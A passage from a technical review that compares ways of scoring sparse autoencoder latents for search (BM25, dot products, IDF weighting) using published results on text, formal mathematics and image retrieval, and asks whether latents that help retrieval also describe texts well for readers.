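None of the studies with readers compared raw and IDF-weighted lists, but several teams have compared raw and weighted latents in search. If IDF raises the latents that set a text apart, weighting should make that text easier to find with a query about it. This evidence is indirect, because a search program adds up scores instead of using a ranked list of latents. But search datasets come with the right answers, so researchers can test thousands of queries without asking people to judge the results.

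Most of the results below use one of two measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the position of the first right answer, while normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) counts every relevant result near the top. If *g_r* is the relevance of the result at rank *r*, then

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{10} g_r / \log_2(r+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

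Suppose a query has one relevant passage, and the search ranks it third. The query's reciprocal rank is 1/3, or 0.33. Its nDCG is 0.5, because the passage contributes 1/log₂4 = 0.5 and would have contributed 1 in first place.

### BM25 with activations instead of word counts

BM25 adds up a contribution from every word that a query and a document share. Rare words contribute more. Repeating a word also helps, but each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula marks down long documents because they contain more of everything. Park and colleagues replace the words with latents and the word counts with activations. The score of passage *d* for query *q* is

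$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i} \mathrm{idf}(i)\, f_q(i)\, f_d(i)$$

with

$$f_d(i) = \frac{z_{d,i}\,(1+k_1)}{z_{d,i} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,L_d/\bar{L}\right)}, \qquad f_q(i) = \frac{z_{q,i}\,(1+k_2)}{z_{q,i} + k_2}$$

The sum covers the latents that are active on both texts. *L_d* is the passage's total activation and *L̄* is the average total, so "length" here has nothing directly to do with the number of words. The constants *k₁* and *k₂* control how quickly the contributions level off, and *b* controls the correction for length. (They are unrelated to the *k* that limits how many latents are active.)

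In the passage about the 1960s, the definitions latent has an activation of 4.94 and the benchmarks latent has 0.90, a ratio of 5.5. With *k₁* = 1.75 and *b* = 0.6, and assuming the passage's total activation is average, the formula turns these into 2.03 and 0.94, a ratio of 2.2. No activation can score more than 2.75. If the passage's total activation were twice the average, the benchmarks latent's score would drop from 0.94 to 0.67.

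These constants are a guess at what Park and colleagues used for their *k* = 32 SAE. Their paper gives 0.6 for *k₁* and 1.75 for *b*, but the two values are probably swapped, because *b* normally lies between 0 and 1. With *b* = 1.75, the bracket in the formula would be negative for any passage with less than 43 per cent of the average total activation.

### BM25 against a plain dot product

Park and colleagues compared this formula with a plain dot product, which multiplies each latent's activation on the query by its activation on the passage and sums the products. In the table below, the first two rows for each SAE use MS MARCO queries, and the other two use the TREC queries of 2019 and 2020. Recall@1000 is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results. The fourth column gives the relative drop calculated from the paper's scores, and the last gives the drop the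 paper reports.

| SAE and measure | BM25 | Dot product | Drop | Drop as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 32, MRR@10 | 0.343 | 0.274 | 20.1% | 19.65% |
| *k* = 32, Recall@1000 | 0.954 | 0.908 | 4.8% | 4.52% |
| *k* = 32, nDCG@10 (2019) | 0.643 | 0.530 | 17.6% | 15.61% |
| *k* = 32, nDCG@10 (2020) | 0.593 | 0.494 | 16.7% | 17.94% |
| *k* = 128, MRR@10 | 0.368 | 0.316 | 14.1% | 14.13% |
| *k* = 128, Recall@1000 | 0.969 | 0.934 | 3.6% | 3.61% |
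| *k* = 128, nDCG@10 (2019) | 0.686 | 0.587 | 14.4% | 13.29% |
| *k* = 128, nDCG@10 (2020) | 0.634 | 0.562 | 11.4% | 10.94% |

Six of the eight printed drops don't match the scores, and rounding can't explain the differences. BM25 still does clearly better on every measure.

Park and colleagues attribute this to IDF, but the dot product also leaves out the levelling-off and the length correction. The levelling-off might account for much of the gain. Suppose a query activates the definitions latent at 5, one passage activates it at 4 and another at 6. In a dot product, the second passage scores 10 points more than the first, though the difference in activation probably means nothing. A latent for the actual subject, with an activation of 1 on both the query and the right passage, adds only 1 point. Under the formula without IDF, with *k₂* at 2.5 and passages of average length, the definitions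 latent separates the two passages by only 0.5 points, while the subject latent still adds 1. So the subject latent can outweigh the definitions latent without any rarity weighting. Setting every IDF weight to 1 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged would show how much IDF adds.

The dot product was also at a disadvantage because it has no constants to tune, while Park and colleagues tuned the constants in their method on the same MS MARCO queries they used to report MRR. This probably matters less, since the gains are about as large on the TREC queries, which they didn't use for tuning.

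A dot product of latents also does not reproduce the way SimLM compares texts. With *k* = 32, comparing the rebuilt embeddings gave an MRR of 0.328, while comparing the latents directly gave 0.274. The direct comparison ignores the overlap between latents' directions, and the index keeps at most 24 latents per passage. BM25 recovers slightly more than this loss, but its best score, 0.368, is below the original embeddings' 0.411.

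Clavié and colleagues made a similar comparison with their token-level SAE for the search model Nomic. The average nDCG@10 across five datasets was 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a dot product. The gap was large for questions answered from Wikipedia (0.577 against 0.273) but small for questions about Covid-19 research (0.783 against 0.747).

The same comparison on SPLADE, the search model that scores a fixed vocabulary, gave the opposite result, with BM25 scoring 0.455 and a dot product 0.568. SPLADE's training discourages entries that are active on many texts, and its scores already include a logarithm, so BM25 corrects for problems that SPLADE doesn't have. This fits the view that BM25 helps SAE latents because some of them are active almost everywhere, although here too the two scoring rules differ in more than IDF.

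### Removing only the IDF weights

Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. Their method for matching theorems, database classes and other items ranks candidates by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. They repeated the ranking without IDF and changed nothing else.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for eight of their tasks, all with the model Gemma 2 9B. Isabelle, like Metamath and HOL Light, is a system for computer-checked proofs, and NELL and DBpedia are databases of general knowledge. The last two columns are comparisons that don't use the SAE's latents.

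| Task | Latents, no weights | Latents with IDF | Model's own vectors | Random units with IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.095 | 0.661 | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.493 | 0.898 | 0.539 | 0.349 |
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.882 | 0.961 | 0.912 | 0.865 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.449 | 0.464 | 0.454 | 0.417 |
| Table columns | 0.685 | 0.856 | 0.766 | 0.647 |
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.938 | 0.976 | 0.931 | 0.901 |
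| Chinese to English terms | 0.404 | 0.754 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.801 | 0.886 | 0.812 | 0.788 |

IDF improved the match on every task, and without it the latents were often worse than the vectors they came from. The gains persisted when Yang and colleagues varied the layer, the SAE and the model. On the Metamath and HOL Light tasks, IDF added between 0.11 and 0.66 in all 78 runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the weighted latents did better in 13 of 14 comparisons, and in the other, a measure on programs, the score fell from 0.448 to 0.442.

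A common latent can make cosine similarity favour the wrong candidate. In an invented example, a theorem about rounding activates a notation latent at 10 and a rounding latent at 2. The right candidate activates notation at 6, rounding at 2 and a fractions latent at 2. A wrong candidate activates notation at 10, rounding at 0 and fractions at 2. Without weights, the wrong candidate scores 0.96 and the right one 0.95, because notation accounts for almost all of both scores. With weights of 0.01 for notation, 5 for rounding and 4 for fractions, the right candidate scores 0.78 and the wrong one almost zero. In a similar real case, the right HOL Light statement for a Lean 4 problem about rounding ranked 131st without weights and first with them.

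The size of the gain depends on how much irrelevant material the items share. Metamath and HOL Light statements look very different from Lean 4, so latents for notation interfere with matching. Isabelle looks more like Lean 4, and its gain is only 0.08. The NELL result is less certain than the others because it comes from 129 queries. Yang and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the 0.038 gain from IDF on that task, but their slightly larger gain of 0.045 over the model's own vectors has a 95 per cent interval from 0.011 to 0.081.

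Two features of the design favour IDF. Yang and colleagues calculate document frequencies from the same candidates they rank, although frequencies from a separate library still gave 0.588 on Metamath, compared with 0.095 without weighting. Each weight also counts twice in the similarity, which reduces the influence of common latents more than it would in a ranked list.

### Do the latents matter, or only the weights?

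Yang and colleagues tested whether IDF helps any sparse code, even one whose units have no meaning, by replacing the SAE's encoder with random patterns. They kept the same number of units (131,072) and set a threshold that left about as many active per token (122.6, against 127.8 in the SAE). With IDF, these random units did worse than the model's own vectors on every task.

IDF didn't consistently help the random units. It raised their score on Chinese terms from 0.482 to 0.533 but lowered it on HOL Light from 0.484 to 0.349. Presumably a rare latent is useful because it responds to something specific, while a random unit may be rare for no useful reason. The random units are an imperfect control because they were spread less evenly. Half the tokens in a sample activated 50 of them or fewer, and 11 per cent of the units were never active in it. But this unevenness seems unlikely to explain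 a gap of 0.5 on Metamath.

Their main worked example is matching "trainstation" in NELL to "RailwayStation" in DBpedia. The model's own vectors rank "RailwayStation" fifth and a class for automobile engines first. With weighted latents, "RailwayStation" ranks first, and two latents, for railroads and for stations, supply 93 per cent of its similarity to the query. The engine class, which shares only unrelated latents and very common ones with the query, falls to fourth.

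Much simpler ways of removing what all the vectors have in common work about as well as IDF on some tasks but much worse on others. Yang and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the model's vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. It scored slightly higher than IDF on NELL (0.989) but much lower on Metamath (0.465), and only 0.136 on Chinese terms. Subtracting the average vector and removing the direction in which the vectors vary most did about as well as IDF on Chinese terms (0.760) but scored only 0.151 on Metamath.

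Rarity weighting raises the latents' score on Metamath from 0.095 to 0.661, but ordinary word matching, with IDF weighting of the words and symbols themselves, scores 0.615. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two weighted methods runs from 0.002 to 0.090. Much of the latents' gain therefore comes from fixing a problem that the unweighted latents created. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model trained for search, reached 0.972 on the same task, although Yang and colleagues point out that it may have seen these theorems in training.

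### Latents against a model's own scoring

Clavié and colleagues also asked whether scoring latents with BM25 can replace a search model's usual scoring. They trained SAEs on the token vectors that three search models produced from general web text, and tested the method on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets on subjects such as finance, science and medicine. The scores are average nDCG@10.

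| Search model | Own scoring | Latents with BM25 | Datasets on which latents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 12 of 15 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | 8 of 15 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 2 of 15 |

The gain for Nomic depends on tuning. Clavié and colleagues adjusted the BM25 settings for each dataset, but they also report Nomic results with default settings for 14 of the 15. On those 14, the latents average 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring.

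The pattern across the three models probably depends more on whether a model keeps its token vectors than on rarity weighting. Contriever and Nomic normally compress a text into one vector, so an SAE that reads every token can recover details that the single vector has lost. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps all its token vectors and finds the best match in the text for each query token. It has not lost those details, so replacing its vectors with latents only discards information.

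Results on the LIMIT benchmark support this reading. Its queries are easy for word matching but very hard for models that use a single vector. In the first 20 results, Contriever found under 3 per cent of the right answers, BM25 on Contriever's latents found 51 per cent, and word matching found 95 per cent.

BM25 also can't make up for what the model hasn't learned. When Clavié and colleagues used BERT, a language model not trained for search, the average score on BEIR was 0.245, compared with 0.419 for BM25 on ordinary words.

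Han and colleagues used an SAE trained on general photographs to apply the same idea to their seven image collections, which contain closely related categories such as 200 species of birds. With BM25 over latents, the first result was right for 72 per cent of query images on average, compared with 86 per cent for the image model's own embeddings. The latents did worse on all seven collections, with the widest gap for birds (47 against 77 per cent) and the narrowest for textures (75 against 76 per cent).

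Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the latents to pick 200 candidates, then using the embeddings to rank them. This gets the first result right 85.7 per cent of the time, against 85.9 per cent for the embeddings alone, with far fewer embedding comparisons. It works because the right image is almost always among the 200 candidates. A rough order is good enough for picking candidates, but someone reading a list of latents needs the best ones at the top.

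### Finding a text and describing it

The programs compare activations, so shuffling the labels among the latents would leave every score in this section unchanged. A latent helps if it is active on the query and the right passage but on few others, even if its label is wrong for the passage, whereas a person reading a list has only the labels to go on.

For example, Park and colleagues' index finds the right passage for the query "when does the fall start", while ordinary BM25 ranks a physics passage about falling objects higher. The query and the right passage share five latents. One is labelled "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", presumably because Autumn is also a name. This latent is useful for retrieving the passage, but its label would be confusing in a list of the passage's concepts.

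The llama latent in the list for the sunburn links could be useful in the same way. If it is rare and a near-copy of the page also activates it, IDF will make it strong evidence that the two pages belong together. A rare latent can identify a text even if it doesn't describe what the text contains.

Yang and colleagues took the five latents that contributed most to each correct match and had a language model sort their labels into types. For NELL and DBpedia, 94 per cent of the labels named a concept, so the latents that identify an item also describe it. For Lean 4 and Metamath, only 39 per cent named a concept, and 55 per cent concerned notation. An unusual symbol can be enough to identify the right theorem among several hundred, but a reader who knows the symbol still doesn't know what the theorem states.

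A match can also depend on far more latents than a reader will look at. In a typical correct match between NELL and DBpedia, one latent supplies half the similarity and two supply 80 per cent. A typical match between Lean 4 and Metamath needs 15 latents to reach half and 88 to reach 80 per cent. IDF could improve such a match by slightly adjusting dozens of latents in the middle of the list without improving the top five.

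Latents with sensible labels can also support wrong matches. Yang and colleagues sampled five random failures from each of ten tasks and found that the latents supporting wrong answers had the same mix of label types as those supporting right ones. In a separate example, a Chinese term meaning "has first name" was matched with "has name" because both activate a latent labelled "variable names in programming code".

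A change can also make search worse but improve the list for readers. Clavié and colleagues found that search got worse when they deleted the most frequent latents. In a list of ten entries, however, more specific latents would replace the deleted ones, and readers might well prefer that list.
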